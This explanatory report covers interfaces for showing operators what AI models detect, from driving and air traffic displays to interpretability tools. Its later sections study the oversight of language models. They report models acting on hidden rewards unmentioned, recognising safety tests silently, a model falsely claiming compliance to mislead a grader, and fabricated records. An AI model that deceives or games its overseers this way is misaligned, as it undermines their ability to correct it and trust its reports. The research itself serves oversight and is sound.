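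The design leaves other explanations open. The last phase had to use different puzzles, which may have been easier. With so few per player, two or three easy positions would account for most of the gain. The players may also have simply learned to distrust the natural-looking move, since by then they had seen many of AlphaZero's moves and the "right" answer was whatever AlphaZero would play. There was no control group to test this. Grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's choices in unrelated positions might have improved as much, and comparing the two groups would show whether the players had learned the concepts or only how AlphaZero tends to play.

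Still, the first phase is informative by itself. Some of the world's strongest players found AlphaZero's move in only a quarter of these positions, which is good evidence that the method finds positions where the program and the experts choose different moves. The evidence that the experts then learned why is much weaker.

### Learning away from the job

The three projects used different standards for a right answer. L'Imperio and colleagues compared the pathologists' scores with how long patients lived, and Delavari and colleagues checked their learners' answers against the recorded sex of the patient. Schut and colleagues could compare the grandmasters' moves only with AlphaZero's. This is sensible because AlphaZero is so strong, but a player could score well by imitating it on a move where it was wrong.

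The lessons also came in different forms. The ophthalmologists heard a description and saw pictures, because the researchers had turned clues from the network into measurable statements about vessels and brightness. The pathologists started from example patches and worked out their own scoring rules. Nobody put the chess concepts into words, which is perhaps one reason the gains are hard to determine. A finding that someone can state is easier to teach and to test on new data. The Augsburg definition, which specified five cells and direct contact, was precise enough for other hospitals to apply.

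All three cases taught experts away from live work, and none tested an operator under time pressure. The learners knew what they were looking for and had nothing else to attend to. Every pair of retinas included one from a man, and every chess puzzle had a move worth finding. At work, a pathologist examines a slide for many things at once, and nobody tells a chess player when a position calls for the unusual idea. The closest evidence on working conditions is the 21.6 seconds for SARIFA, which measures how long the scoring takes, not whether a busy pathologist would remember to do it. Unlike a pathologist, who can re-examine a slide, a driver who misses the ice at the junction can't look again.

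## Choosing how to show a finding to an operator

The ice at the junction involves two findings that need different displays. The first is that the road there freezes on clear mornings even when it looks dry. Drivers can learn this lasting pattern before they set out, from pictures and a short explanation. The second is that there is ice on the road now. This is useful only as drivers approach the junction, and at 50 km/h a car covers about 28 metres in a two-second glance. A marker on the road or a spoken word might work, but a chart would not.

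The choice also depends on the viewer's expertise. Most operators know their job well but know little about the model. A power-grid controller won't get much from a plot whose axes are "component 1" and "component 2", although an engineer debugging the model may want it.

The same system may therefore need several displays. *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* (2026) proposes two for an automated agent that plans aircraft movements, one for live work and one for checking the agent beforehand. During live work, controllers would see the planned routes, the instructions ready to send to pilots, and conflict alerts. They could also call up the agent's reasons, but these would mainly be used in the earlier checks. The developers have built prototypes of both displays but have not yet evaluated them with controllers. In *Training Human-Robot Teams by Improving Transparency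 Through a Virtual Spectator Interface* (2025), the explanation comes after the mission, when trainees review it with their own steering and braking shown on screen, along with outlines and highlights that help them understand what their robot teammate did.

### Forms of display

An overlay marks the finding on the operator's view of the scene. To draw one, the software needs to know where the hazard is relative to the viewer. In a simple camera model, a point *X* metres to the side and *Z* metres ahead appears

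*x* = *f* × *X* / *Z*

pixels from the centre of the picture, where *f* depends on the lens. If *f* is 1,000, ice 1 metre to the right and 20 metres ahead appears 50 pixels right of centre. If the system misjudges the distance as 10 metres, it draws the marker at 100 pixels, perhaps on the kerb. Overlays are quick to read, but they fail when the position is wrong or when so many markers appear that they hide the road.

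Overlays can also show what a system predicts. *Online World Modeling Enables Real-World Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observation* (2026) describes a robot that plans using internal numbers, which a separate decoder turns into lines on a picture. In a block-pushing task, the block's predicted path stays still until the robot's arm reaches it, so a practitioner can see the robot has learned that blocks move only when something touches them. *DREAMSTEER* (2026) uses a *world model*, a network that predicts how the robot's surroundings will change, and shows whole predicted video frames beside the real ones. In one example, the frames show a light coming on after a robot flips the switch.

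These pictures can mislead in a way that ordinary video cannot. In *Enfold* (2026), for example, the robot acts directly on its internal numbers, and the decoded picture is only for people. A faulty decoder may make a good plan look strange or a bad plan look sensible.

To make a saliency map, software estimates how much a small change to each pixel would change the model's output, then colours the pixels accordingly. The map shows which parts of the image the model responded to, but not what it detected there, and some kinds of map fail the random-weights test. Saliency maps are more suitable for an auditor with a question about one decision than for a driver.

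Two-dimensional maps of embeddings place similar situations close together. Principal component analysis, a common way to make them, uses the two directions in which the embeddings vary most as axes. *Σ-LeWM* (2026) draws such maps for a robot's world model and colours the points by physical quantities. In a task with a gear, the states in which the robot succeeded occupy a separate region. A supervisor could in principle use the map to see when the robot's current state leaves that region.

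A map can hide a hazard in the dimensions it leaves out. If a map of the imaginary driving system showed only the first two numbers of each embedding, (0.1, 0.8, 0.3) and (0.1, 0.8, 0.9) would land on the same spot, however different the roads were. A new hazard could therefore appear in the middle of a familiar region. *Σ-LeWM* supports its maps with linear probes tested on new data. *Enfold* uses colour to show a third dimension, converting the first three components into amounts of red, green and blue and colouring each patch of the scene accordingly. The gripper and the object it is handling have similar colours.

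A list of active concepts is simpler to read. Each probe or sparse-autoencoder feature supplies a number, and the software lists the largest, such as "wet surface 0.88, low sun 0.40". This works only if the names are right. *Concept-SAE* (2025) explains that the usual way of naming features in vision models mainly confirms whether a model uses concepts people already have, so a hazard nobody has described may be missing from the list or mislabelled.

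Example cases avoid the naming problem. The software finds the past situations whose embeddings are closest to that of the present one and shows them with their outcomes. The pathologists who learned to recognise tumour cells beside fat started from examples like these. But the nearest cases may be similar for an irrelevant reason, such as coming from the same hospital, and a handful of them is too few to estimate risk reliably. If the car skidded on three of the five most similar mornings, the true rate of skidding could plausibly be from 15% to 95%.

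Counterfactual pairs, like the altered eye photographs, show the operator what the model's output depends on. They take time to compare, and the generator may change features other than the intended one, so they belong in training and review.

A plain sentence is quick to understand, and an operator can hear it without looking away. The safest kind, such as "Ice likely at the next junction," is a template that the software fills in from a tested probe. Newer methods give a model's internal numbers to a language model and ask it to describe them, which allows for a much wider range of findings. Huang and colleagues warn that the resulting text may describe things that the original model's computation doesn't support. They also warn that verbs such as "believes" and "wants" encourage people to treat statistical structure as intention.

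### Activation atlases and the noodles

*Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* (2019), by Shan Carter and colleagues at Google and OpenAI, combines a map of embeddings with generated pictures. It applies the method to InceptionV1, a network that classifies photographs. The researchers ran a million photographs through the network and recorded its internal numbers for one random patch of each. Software arranged these million records in two dimensions, with similar ones close together. The researchers then laid a grid over the map, averaged the internal numbers in each cell, and generated a picture for each cell by adjusting an image until it produced numbers similar to the average.

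They also labelled each cell with the category it most supported. To estimate the support for "wok", the software multiplied each internal number by the rate at which the wok score rises with that number, then added the results. For instance, if a number is 2 and raising it by 1 would raise the score by 0.3, it contributes 0.6. The finished atlas is a sheet of small pictures in which animal heads give way to fur, then legs, then bare ground, beaches and water.

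A variant of the atlas compares two categories by arranging pictures according to which category each supports more. For frying pans and woks, the pictures differed in shape, as expected, but noodles also appeared on the wok side. When the researchers pasted noodles into the corner of frying-pan photographs, the network misclassified them 45% of the time, according to OpenAI. Adding a picture of a baseball to a photograph of a grey whale could make the network classify it as a great white shark, apparently because the same detector responded to red stitching and to a shark's teeth and pink mouth. Across ten such patches, each tested on 1,000 photographs, the network's answer changed to the intended category for about two in five photographs.

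The atlas revealed these weaknesses before anyone knew to look for them. But the researchers chose their examples, and they say many comparisons would produce no such patch. They also tested only one network. An atlas changes with the projection settings and grid size, and averaging within a cell can hide a feature. It is also hard to compare the atlases of two slightly different models, which is a problem for a team that updates its model every month.

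An atlas is a tool for examining a system before it goes into use. Someone supervising a kitchen robot would want to know that the robot may mistake a pan of noodles for a wok, but would not want to study an atlas to learn this.

### The CoinRun interface

In CoinRun, a simple video game, a character runs and jumps past enemies and buzzsaws to reach a coin. In 2020 researchers built an interface for a network that had learned to play it. At every step the network produced a value estimate, roughly its probability of finishing the level, and the interface showed which objects on the screen raised or lowered that estimate.

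To do this, the researchers took a hidden layer of the network and scaled its numbers up from zero to their actual values in ten steps. They calculated each number's contribution as

contribution = *h* × (average rate at which the estimate changes with *h*)

where *h* is the number's actual value and the average runs over the ten steps. The contributions add up, approximately, to the difference between the network's estimate and the one it would give if the whole layer were zero. A second calculation grouped numbers that tended to contribute together, and most of the groups turned out to correspond to objects, such as coins or buzzsaws. The interface gave each group a colour and drew circles on the game screen, with good news in one picture and bad news in another. A viewer could step through a recorded game and watch the circles grow and shrink.

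The network failed fewer than one level in a hundred, and the interface helped explain several of these failures. In one, a moving enemy briefly hid a buzzsaw. The network had no memory, so it steered as if the buzzsaw had gone, and the character landed on it. The researchers also searched for sudden changes in the estimate. It once rose from 95% to 98% because the network misidentified a curved yellow-brown shape in the background as a coin. Another time it fell from 94% to 85% because the network misidentified its own crouching character as a buzzsaw. These two errors each lasted a single step and did not affect play.

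The hidden buzzsaw is the most interesting case for an operator. A person watching the screen would remember the buzzsaw and notice that its circle had vanished, so a display of what a system currently detects can also reveal what it has stopped detecting.

The researchers checked the interface by altering the network. When they removed the buzzsaw group from its calculations, the share of levels the network lost to buzzsaws rose from 0.37% to 12.76%, while the share lost to enemies hardly changed. But when they made the buzzsaws invisible in the game, the original network lost 32.20% of levels to them. The altered network must have had another way of detecting buzzsaws that the interface did not show.

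The interface also depended on how many levels the network had trained on. Two researchers judged an average of 20% of features interpretable in networks trained on 100 levels and 84% in networks trained on 100,000. These judgements were subjective. The researchers suggested that varied training produces interpretable features, but called this explanation highly unproven. If it is right, it may be harder to build a display for a delivery robot trained on a single campus than for one trained in many cities.

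Researchers now mostly use other tools. *Visual Exploration of Feature Relationships in Sparse Autoencoders with Curated Concepts* (2025) cites two for mapping embeddings, WizMap and Embedding Atlas. *ConceptViz* (2025) lets a user search for a language model's features by concept, then test a match by changing the input or by strengthening the feature and reading the new output. SAEfarer, the tool in *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), ranks a text classifier's features and relates them to its errors. Circuit Tracer draws the chain of features that leads to a language model's output. These tools are for people who study models, and most deal with text.

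### Alarms, uncertainty and detail

Whether a finding should always be visible or appear only as an alert depends partly on how rare the hazard is. Suppose there is ice on 10 of 1,000 approaches to the junction. The system detects the ice 9 times, but also raises a false alarm on 5% of the 990 approaches without ice, or about 50 times. Only 9 of the roughly 59 alarms, or 15%, are correct. A small indicator that is always in view wouldn't interrupt drivers, but they might not look at it at the right moment.

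One rule is to raise an alarm when

*p* > *c* / *L*

where *p* is the probability of the hazard, *c* is the cost of an unnecessary alarm and *L* is the loss that a warning would prevent. If *L* is 50 times *c*, an alarm is worthwhile at any probability above 2%. At that level, though, about 49 alarms in 50 would be false, and drivers who stop listening lose the benefit of the true one. The cost *c* therefore has to include the damage to later alarms, which pushes the threshold up. A reasonable compromise is a quiet indicator for moderate probabilities and a sound for high ones.

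An operator needs to know why a finding is uncertain, as well as how uncertain it is. An 80% chance of ice could mean that the camera has a poor view, in which case the driver should look harder, or that this kind of sheen is ice four times in five, in which case looking harder won't help. Displaying the reason ("camera obscured") is more useful here than displaying a more precise percentage.

Some air traffic displays can look more precise than the data behind them. The solution space diagram is a circle around an aircraft in which each point stands for a possible heading and speed. Wedges mark the combinations that would bring the aircraft too close to another, so a controller looks for a gap between them. The software may draw the wedges from positions that aircraft broadcast, which field studies have found to be up to 7.5 nautical miles from the radar positions. Such an error can create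 a gap where no safe route exists, and it looks as sharp as a real gap. In one version, clicking on a wedge highlights the aircraft responsible, so the controller can check whether the wedge lines up with it.

How much detail to show is a separate choice. A common approach is progressive disclosure, showing a summary first and the rest on request. The *Human-system Interface Style Guide for ACORN Control System* (2026), written for a particle accelerator, tells designers to combine raw data into summaries such as "OPEN" or "CLOSED" wherever possible. It also requires every summary to give experts a way to reach the underlying data.

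More detail does not necessarily make people readier to take advice. In *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*, Westin, Borst and colleagues tested this with 34 air traffic controllers in Italy and Sweden. An AI agent advised a turn to keep two aircraft apart. Some displays showed only a line for the new heading, others added the solution space diagram, and others added a written explanation that included the distance the agent was aiming for. The researchers expected more detail to improve the controllers' responses, but they found no significant overall effect, and the trend was in the opposite direction.

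The likely reason is that the detail made disagreements visible. Controllers whose preferred distance was very different from the agent's generally responded less favourably as the explanations grew more detailed. Westin and colleagues conclude that transparency should aim for understanding rather than agreement. But the controllers' ratings of their own understanding did not clearly rise with the extra detail either, and the experiment used only two traffic situations.

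### Showing the constraints of the work

The displays so far start from something the model has detected, but *Ecological Interface Design* (Vicente and Rasmussen, 1992) starts from the operator's work. It addresses accidents in places such as nuclear power stations, where the worst events tend to be ones that neither operators nor designers expected. Designers cannot provide an alarm for a fault they have not thought of, but they can display the relationships that hold whenever the plant is working properly.

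If 10 litres a second flow into a water tank and 8 flow out, the contents should grow by 2 litres a second. If the gauge shows them shrinking by 1, then 3 litres a second are unaccounted for. With three separate dials, the operator has to do the sum to find the mismatch. A display that draws the two flows and the change in level together makes it obvious, whether the cause is a leak, a stuck valve or a broken sensor.

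In the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, operators judged the amount of cooling water in the reactor system from the level in one vessel, the pressuriser. This usually worked, but it failed once the water began to boil and steam took up space elsewhere in the system. The operators wrongly concluded that there was plenty of water. They had in effect learned a shortcut, and the display did not show when the shortcut stopped working. Vicente and Rasmussen argue that the display should have shown them directly that the water had reached boiling conditions.

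To decide what to display, designers describe the plant at several levels. In process control these are its purpose, its flows of mass and energy, its functions such as cooling, its components, and their appearance and location. The level above an item explains why it is there, and the level below explains how it works. Vicente and Rasmussen give three rules for the screen. Operators should be able to act directly on the objects they see, and each cue should consistently represent one constraint. The screen should also show all the levels, so that operators can reason through an unfamiliar problem without keeping a model of the whole plant in their heads.

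Designers using this approach can display only the constraints they know about, which is an important limit when the goal is to show operators what they have overlooked. A trained model could help designers find more constraints. Suppose a model leads researchers to a link between ice and two measurements, road temperature and dew point, and the researchers confirm it with instruments. Designers could then plot the two measurements against each other and shade the region where ice forms. A road crew could see how close the morning's conditions are to the shaded region, even if the model's ice detector had failed. The plot could also be used for teaching, much as *Ecological Approach to Train Air Traffic Control* uses the solution space diagram to train novices.

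*Ecological Interface Design* (Bennett and Flach, 2019) reviewed more than thirty years of this work. It found that the approach had significantly improved performance where physical laws govern the task, as in process control, but that researchers had largely ignored tasks governed by people's intentions. The evidence is therefore good for showing operators ice or the state of a power station, but the approach is much less tested for showing whether a cyclist is about to turn. *Ironies of Generative AI* (2024) proposes extending it to generative AI tools such as coding assistants.

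### The design space in 2026

The range of possible displays of model internals is much wider than the range that exists. In November 2026 Huang and colleagues set out a design space with four dimensions:

- what the user does with the internals (inspects, steers or edits them);
- which internals (activations, components, circuits or parameters);
- what the internals stand for (a concept, a computation, information about the user, or a behaviour);
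- the purpose (understanding the model, making sense of the world, supporting decisions, auditing or control).

That makes 3 × 4 × 4 × 5 = 240 combinations, though some are impossible. Huang and colleagues placed eleven existing interfaces in the space. Most serve auditors and researchers, and the three for lay users all concern chatbots. Only two are meant for decision support, and both show a chatbot's likely behaviour. An ice warning drawn from a car's internal numbers would combine inspection, activations, a concept and decision support, which none of the eleven does. The eleven are examples rather than a complete count, but the gap is large for anyone interested in operators.

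Huang and colleagues also found that interpretability tools for world models are largely absent, even though a robot's world model is an obvious place to look for regularities in its surroundings. This information seems to be accessible. Zhang (2026), in *What Do World Models Learn in RL?*, used linear probes to read object positions and scores from two world models trained on the video games Breakout and Pong. Shifting the models' internal numbers in the directions the probes had found changed their predictions to match. Such readings would still have to be turned into a display that an operator can use.

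CORDIS, the European Union's research database, describes a tool for power grids, railways and air traffic that gives operators AI recommendations with visualisations of their context.

### A proposal for combat

*War Elephants* (Feldman, Dant and Dreany, 2024) proposes that military AI operators monitor the neural networks inside autonomous weapons, using screens that show the activity of a network's layers in real time. In some ancient armies, a handler called a mahout steered the elephant while soldiers fought from its back. The AI operators would likewise manage the networks and leave the fighting to others. Ideally, several models would run side by side, so that the operators could switch to another when one was performing poorly, or turn the AI off. If the same anomaly appeared across many of the networks, the weapons would have to disengage. If jamming cut communications, AI assistants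 trained on the operators' decisions would take over.

The idea has some appeal, since a network's internal activity might become unusual before its outputs go wrong. But Feldman and colleagues report no prototype, experiment or user data, and they borrow their sample displays from other people's work. They describe the activity of a good model as complex, neither too simple nor chaotic, which gives an operator little guidance in battle.

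As an inexpensive first test, researchers could show operators recordings of network activity, half of them from just before a failure, and see whether these operators spot the failures sooner than colleagues who watch only the outputs. Researchers should also test an automatic detector this way, because software may well be better than people at noticing unusual activations.

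## Showing what a language model has noticed but not said

Unlike drivers, people who supervise a language model can ask the system what it has found. For example, an overseer who suspects that a coding agent has broken something can ask it. But the training that shaped the agent's other outputs also shaped its reply. A model can encode something about the user, the task or the setting, and act on it, without mentioning it in anything it writes.

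*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a small case from Anthropic. Researchers asked the company's model Claude Opus 4.6 for a random odd number between 0 and 100, and it always gave one. When they added a line of code to its instructions that implied a reward for even numbers, it almost always gave an even number, such as 42, and never mentioned the reward. Anyone who read only the reply would have taken the 42 for a careless mistake. The effect is fragile and did not seem to reappear on Anthropic's public service.

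### The diamond in the vault

Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu described the general problem in a 2021 report for the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit. In their thought experiment, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault full of cameras and machinery. Part of the system, the predictor, predicts what the cameras will show if a plan is carried out. People choose a plan by watching the predicted video and checking that the diamond is still there at the end.

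Suppose that under one plan a thief takes the diamond and puts a picture of it in front of the camera. The predicted video looks fine. But to produce it, the predictor presumably had to compute that the picture would be there, so its internal numbers encode the theft.

An obvious remedy is to train another component, a reporter, to read those numbers and answer questions such as "Is the diamond in the vault?" People supply the answers for cases they understand, and training adjusts the reporter until it agrees with them. But two very different reporters would pass this training. One translates what the predictor encodes into an honest answer, while the other predicts what a person watching the cameras would believe and gives that as its answer. Their answers differ only when the cameras mislead the person, which is when people most need the reporter.

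Labelling mistakes make this worse. If people label 1,000 cases and misleading camera footage causes them to get five wrong, the honest reporter matches 995 labels and the one that imitates human belief matches all 1,000, so training favours the imitator. Even with perfect labels, the imitator may be easier to learn, because the honest reporter has to connect human concepts with the predictor's, which may not include one that corresponds neatly to "diamond". Christiano, Cotra and Xu considered several remedies, such as penalising complicated reporters, and for each described a case in which it would fail. They wanted a method that works even in the worst case, so their counterexamples don't rule out one that usually works.

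Such methods are hard to test because researchers need to know what a model encodes to check the results, so they usually plant the knowledge themselves. In 2023 Alex Mallen and colleagues trained language models to make systematic mistakes whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt, then used probes to look for the right answers inside the models. The best probe recovered 89% of the gap in AUROC between prompts where the model answered truthfully and prompts where it did not, and 75% on questions harder than those used to fit the probe. The second result is encouraging because overseers will also need probes fitted on cases they can check to work on cases they can't. But a model trained to make mistakes on cue is much simpler than one that encodes knowledge its supervisors lack.

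### Asking an oracle

A probe tests for one property, chosen in advance. Newer methods use a language model to turn activations, the numbers a model computes internally for each word or part of a word, into sentences.

The simplest method, Patchscopes (Ghandeharioun et al., 2024), needs no training. The researcher copies an activation from one run of a model and pastes it into another run, in place of a word in a specially written prompt. If the prompt sets up a pattern of repeated words, such as "cat, cat; hello, hello", the model may continue it by writing the word that the pasted activation stands for. Results depend heavily on the prompt, because the model was never trained on pasted activations.

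LatentQA, which Alexander Pan and colleagues introduced the same year, adds that preparation. The researchers tell a model to behave in some way, such as talking like a pirate, and save its activations during a conversation. They then train a copy of the model to answer questions about those activations, such as "What is the assistant's tone?" They know the right answers because they wrote the instructions.

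Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, broadened this training in the hope that the copy, which they call an oracle, would answer questions of any kind. The oracle's prompt contains a question and a placeholder for each activation. At each placeholder, early in the network, the software changes the oracle's own numbers *h* to

*h* + ‖*h*‖ × *v* / ‖*v*‖

where *v* is the activation under study and ‖ ‖ means length. This keeps the direction of *v* but gives it the same length as *h*, so that it neither swamps the oracle nor disappears. If *h* is (3, 4), which has length 5, and *v* is (0, 2), the result is (3, 4) + (0, 5) = (3, 9).

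The oracle was trained on about a million examples. Some were LatentQA-style questions, and others were yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether a film review was positive. In the rest, the oracle had to predict up to 20 of the tokens (words or parts of words) just before or after the ones whose activations it received. In every case, it was trained to make the known answer more probable.

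The researchers tested the oracles on models that another team had trained to keep secrets. Each of 20 models hinted at a secret word but never wrote it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used the models' internals. With models that secretly followed coded instructions, the figures were 59% and 52%. One question to the oracle also replaced a purpose-built procedure for each task. However, on one of the three kinds of secret, the oracle did worse than a trick that ignores the internals and gets the model to complete a sentence beginning "The secret is".

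### What oracles get wrong

An oracle nearly always produces an answer, whether or not the activations contain one. In *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026) tried the published oracles on geometry, physics and logic problems, and a judge classified 49.4% of the answers as vague. When they asked for the result of an arithmetic problem before the model had written it, the oracle kept answering 10 and 12, although the true answers ranged from −8,369 to 138.

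They also suspected that the oracle produced many of its good answers by reconstructing the text, which it could do because it had been trained to recover nearby words. If so, the overseer might as well read the text. To check, they found 54 passages that a model had written both for a complete problem and for one with an essential fact missing. The wording was identical, but the model's internal state differed. The oracle gave the same answer for both problems in 53 of the 54 cases, and it never identified the missing fact.

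In a harder test, the oracle had to explain why a model was about to abandon a line of reasoning. About 10% of its answers were correct and specific. This fell to about 5% when the researchers excluded cases that a language model could answer from the preceding text. The oracle was better at detecting when the researchers had interfered with a model. When they nudged a model towards pirate talk, the oracle detected the change while the model's writing still looked normal.

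Some of these failures have simple fixes. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, found that oracles often default to "No". On one test for flattery of the user, an oracle was right only 50% of the time, but how strongly it leaned towards "Yes" separated the cases with an AUROC of 0.83. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) deals with a similar bias by asking whether a model believes it is in evaluation or in deployment, then asking again with the options swapped.

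Bauer and colleagues also asked the oracle the secret-word question ten times and kept an answer only if at least eight of the ten agreed. Accuracy rose from 46.6% to 94.3%, but only 19.4% of the questions still had an answer. Out of 1,000 questions, an operator would see about 11 wrong answers instead of 534, and about 183 right ones instead of 466. A display built this way would be blank four times in five, which is probably better than one that is wrong about half the time. Requiring agreement doesn't filter out consistent errors, though, such as always answering 10 or 12.

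### Descriptions that nobody asked for

The wording of any question gives an oracle material for a made-up answer. Someone also has to think of the question, which is hard when the information has been overlooked. A *natural language autoencoder* needs no question. It converts an activation into a few short paragraphs of English and then reconstructs the activation from them, much as a sparse autoencoder does with a different intermediate form.

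It consists of two more copies of the model. The verbaliser receives an activation *h* and writes a description *z*. The reconstructor receives only the description and tries to recover the activation. Training minimises the average of

‖*h* − *R*(*z*)‖²

where *R*(*z*) is the reconstructor's attempt. The reconstructor learns by ordinary correction of its errors, and the verbaliser by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for descriptions that lead to a smaller error. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report the result as the share of variance explained. If guessing the average activation every time gives an error of 0.5 and the autoencoder's error is 0.15, it explains 1 − 0.15/0.5 = 70%. Theirs reached 60–80%.

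The formula doesn't reward descriptions for being true or even readable, so the two copies could in principle develop a private code. To make this less likely, the researchers first trained both on summaries of texts and used a penalty to keep the verbaliser close to ordinary language. They then checked for a code by paraphrasing finished descriptions or translating them into French. This made the reconstructions only slightly worse, so most of the information must lie in the descriptions' ordinary meaning.

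They also tested whether a description captured something the model was using. Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the description of its activations at the end of that line already mentioned "rabbit". The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse in the description, converted both versions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's activations. The model stopped using "rabbit" as the rhyme, and about half the time it ended the second line with "mouse" or "house" instead.

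The method was most useful for problems nobody would have known to ask about. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian or another language. The descriptions mentioned Russian long before the model wrote any, and even before the message gave any plausible clue, as if the user's "real" language were Russian. This led the researchers to look for, and find, training examples in which someone had translated the question into English but left the answer in the original language.

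Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) summarises a more formal test. AI agents investigated a model that its developers had given a hidden motive to exploit known flaws in the system that scored its answers. Without access to the training data, agents with the autoencoder uncovered the motive 12–15% of the time, compared with less than 3% for agents with other tools.

### How far to believe a description

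Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report a substantial rate of false claims, which stayed about the same throughout training. One description of a text about Korean historical records, for example, named a chronicle that the text never mentioned. Broad themes were more reliable than names and quotations, and a claim that recurred across several neighbouring tokens was more likely to be true. The researchers therefore read the descriptions for repeated themes and confirm anything important by other means.

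*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) argues that the training objective makes such errors likely, since a description can be rewarded without ruling anything out. Denamganaï took descriptions from one published autoencoder and used the reconstructor to compare them with alternatives. The right description scored higher than descriptions of other conversations in all 320 comparisons, but higher than a copy with a single false claim only 60.2% of the time. With 35 such pairs, the true rate could be from about 47% to 73%, so it may be no better than chance. A human overseer would probably do worse, because the test compared the reconstructor's guesses with the real activation, which people can't read.

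Those false claims were about the conversation, so anyone could check them against the transcript. Claims about what a model plans or intends matter more to an overseer, but as with the vault, nobody has the correct answers to check them against.

One way around this is to check whether a description helps people predict what the model will do. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) gave an AI agent a conversation and a proposed change to the prompt, and asked whether the model's behaviour would change. In one case, Gemma 3 misdescribed some code in 26 of 30 replies. Renaming two parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b" cut this to 1 in 30. Agents with an activation oracle, a natural language autoencoder or a sparse autoencoder predicted such effects no better than agents with only the transcript.

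The autoencoder's descriptions almost always mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but they explicitly linked the two as cause and effect for only 0.6% of the changes that made a difference. In Endsley's terms, they might help an overseer with perception but offer little help with projection. The result also suggests that success with planted secrets may not carry over to behaviour that arises on its own.

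Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, looked for knowledge that nobody had planted. They gave Qwen3-8B, a small open model, blog posts, old books and student essays, and asked it for the blogger's age group, the book's period and the student's native language. They worded each question 32 ways, and with almost every wording the model did better when it read descriptions of its own activations than when it read the text. The model evidently encoded clues about the writers that it could not use when asked directly.

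However, Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model, did far better than either using only the text. An overseer with access to a stronger model may therefore not need the weaker one's internals for facts of this sort, but this option is not available when overseeing the strongest model.

Bazzani and Mossing also tried to reduce the false claims by rewarding accuracy. When they did this throughout training, the descriptions became vague. For example, one text was about a Korean language event with Cornell gift cards as a prize. The ordinary autoencoder wrongly placed the event at Berkeley and at Loyola Chicago, while the one trained for accuracy described only an academic event in a "likely university setting". Rewarding accuracy only during a short final phase made the checkable claims considerably more accurate with little loss of detail.

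The computation required is another obstacle to a live display. The verbaliser generates about 500 tokens for every token it reads, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to run it on the whole of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens. For now, these descriptions are better suited to reviews after the event.

### Recognising a test without mentioning it

Before releasing a model, Anthropic puts it in simulated situations where it could do harm. In one, the model learns that an engineer, Kyle, is going to replace it and is having an affair, and the researchers see whether it blackmails him. Good behaviour is less reassuring if the model has recognised the situation as a test. Models sometimes write that they suspect a test, but they may also notice one without writing anything about it.

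In a run where Opus 4.6 chose not to blackmail Kyle, a description of its activations included the sentence "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me," but the model's written reasoning contained no such suspicion.

To find out how common this was, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took 50 random tokens from each of the model's responses and had a grader check the descriptions of those tokens for signs that the model recognized a test. They flagged a response if even one description showed such signs. On a test of whether the model would do damage while coding, for example by deleting important files, they flagged 16% of responses, although the model never mentioned a test. They flagged 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a popular set of programming problems, and under 1% in ordinary conversations with users who had agreed to share their data. Of the 16 evaluations examined,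 10 had rates above 5%, and in seven of those the model had not mentioned any suspicion that it was being tested.

Nobody can check these figures directly against what the model registered, so the researchers tried to change what it registered and see whether the figures followed. When they pushed the model's activations towards or away from a concept vector for being tested, the flagged share rose or fell accordingly. They also rewrote test questions to read like real requests, for example by turning a formal chemistry problem into a message from someone who had just run the experiment. The share fell or stayed the same on all 11 rewritten evaluations, though some of the differences were too small to mean much.

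This is good evidence that the descriptions track something to do with being tested. The percentages are less informative, because the rule flags a response if even one of its 50 descriptions is positive. If the grader wrongly marked one description in 1,000 as positive, the rule would flag about 5% of responses by mistake. The rule can also miss suspicions that the model states openly. In the blackmail test, the model wrote about its suspicions more often than the descriptions showed them, apparently because the 50 tokens rarely fell near the relevant sentence.

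A later model, Claude Mythos Preview, provided a more troubling example during training. It was instructed not to use macros, a kind of shortcut in code, but it used one anyway and added a line to its program stating that it had not. Its written output gave no reason, but the descriptions of its activations mentioned a grader and presented the line as a way to mislead it. Someone overseeing the model who read only the program might have believed the line.

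Bazzani and Mossing studied a more mundane version of the same problem. They gave Qwen3-8B clerical tasks that it could not complete because a tool was broken, and kept the runs in which the model made up a record and did not admit it. Some descriptions of those passages contained phrases such as "mock license records". The method raised false alarms on only about 1% of honest transcripts. Such a warning could help operators, since an invented record looks the same as a real one.

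### Dashboards for ordinary users

Two dashboards for ordinary users rely on probes and concept vectors rather than written descriptions. These methods need little enough compute to run during a conversation.

TalkTuner, which Yida Chen and colleagues presented in 2024, shows what a chatbot has inferred about the person using it. Probes read an open model's guesses about the user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from its internal activations, and a panel beside the conversation displays the guesses as they change. Users can also correct them. A chatbot rarely states such guesses, although they can affect its advice.

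Nineteen people tried the dashboard. They liked seeing what the chatbot had inferred about them, felt more in control, and found that the dashboard helped them expose biased replies. The last result suggests that they understood the chatbot somewhat better, because a user who sees only one reply can't tell that a richer or older person would have received a different one. But the study was small, relied largely on what people said about the experience, and did not establish whether they became better at predicting the chatbot's behaviour.

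Neural Transparency, by Sheer Karny, Anthony Baez and Pat Pataranutaporn (2025), describes software for people who design their own chatbots by writing instructions. Before any conversation starts, the software shows how strongly the instructions push the model towards traits such as empathy, toxicity and sycophancy. Each trait has a concept vector, which the researchers made by contrasting instructions for the trait with instructions for its opposite. The software measures how far the activation at the end of the user's instructions points along that vector, and displays the scores in a circular chart.

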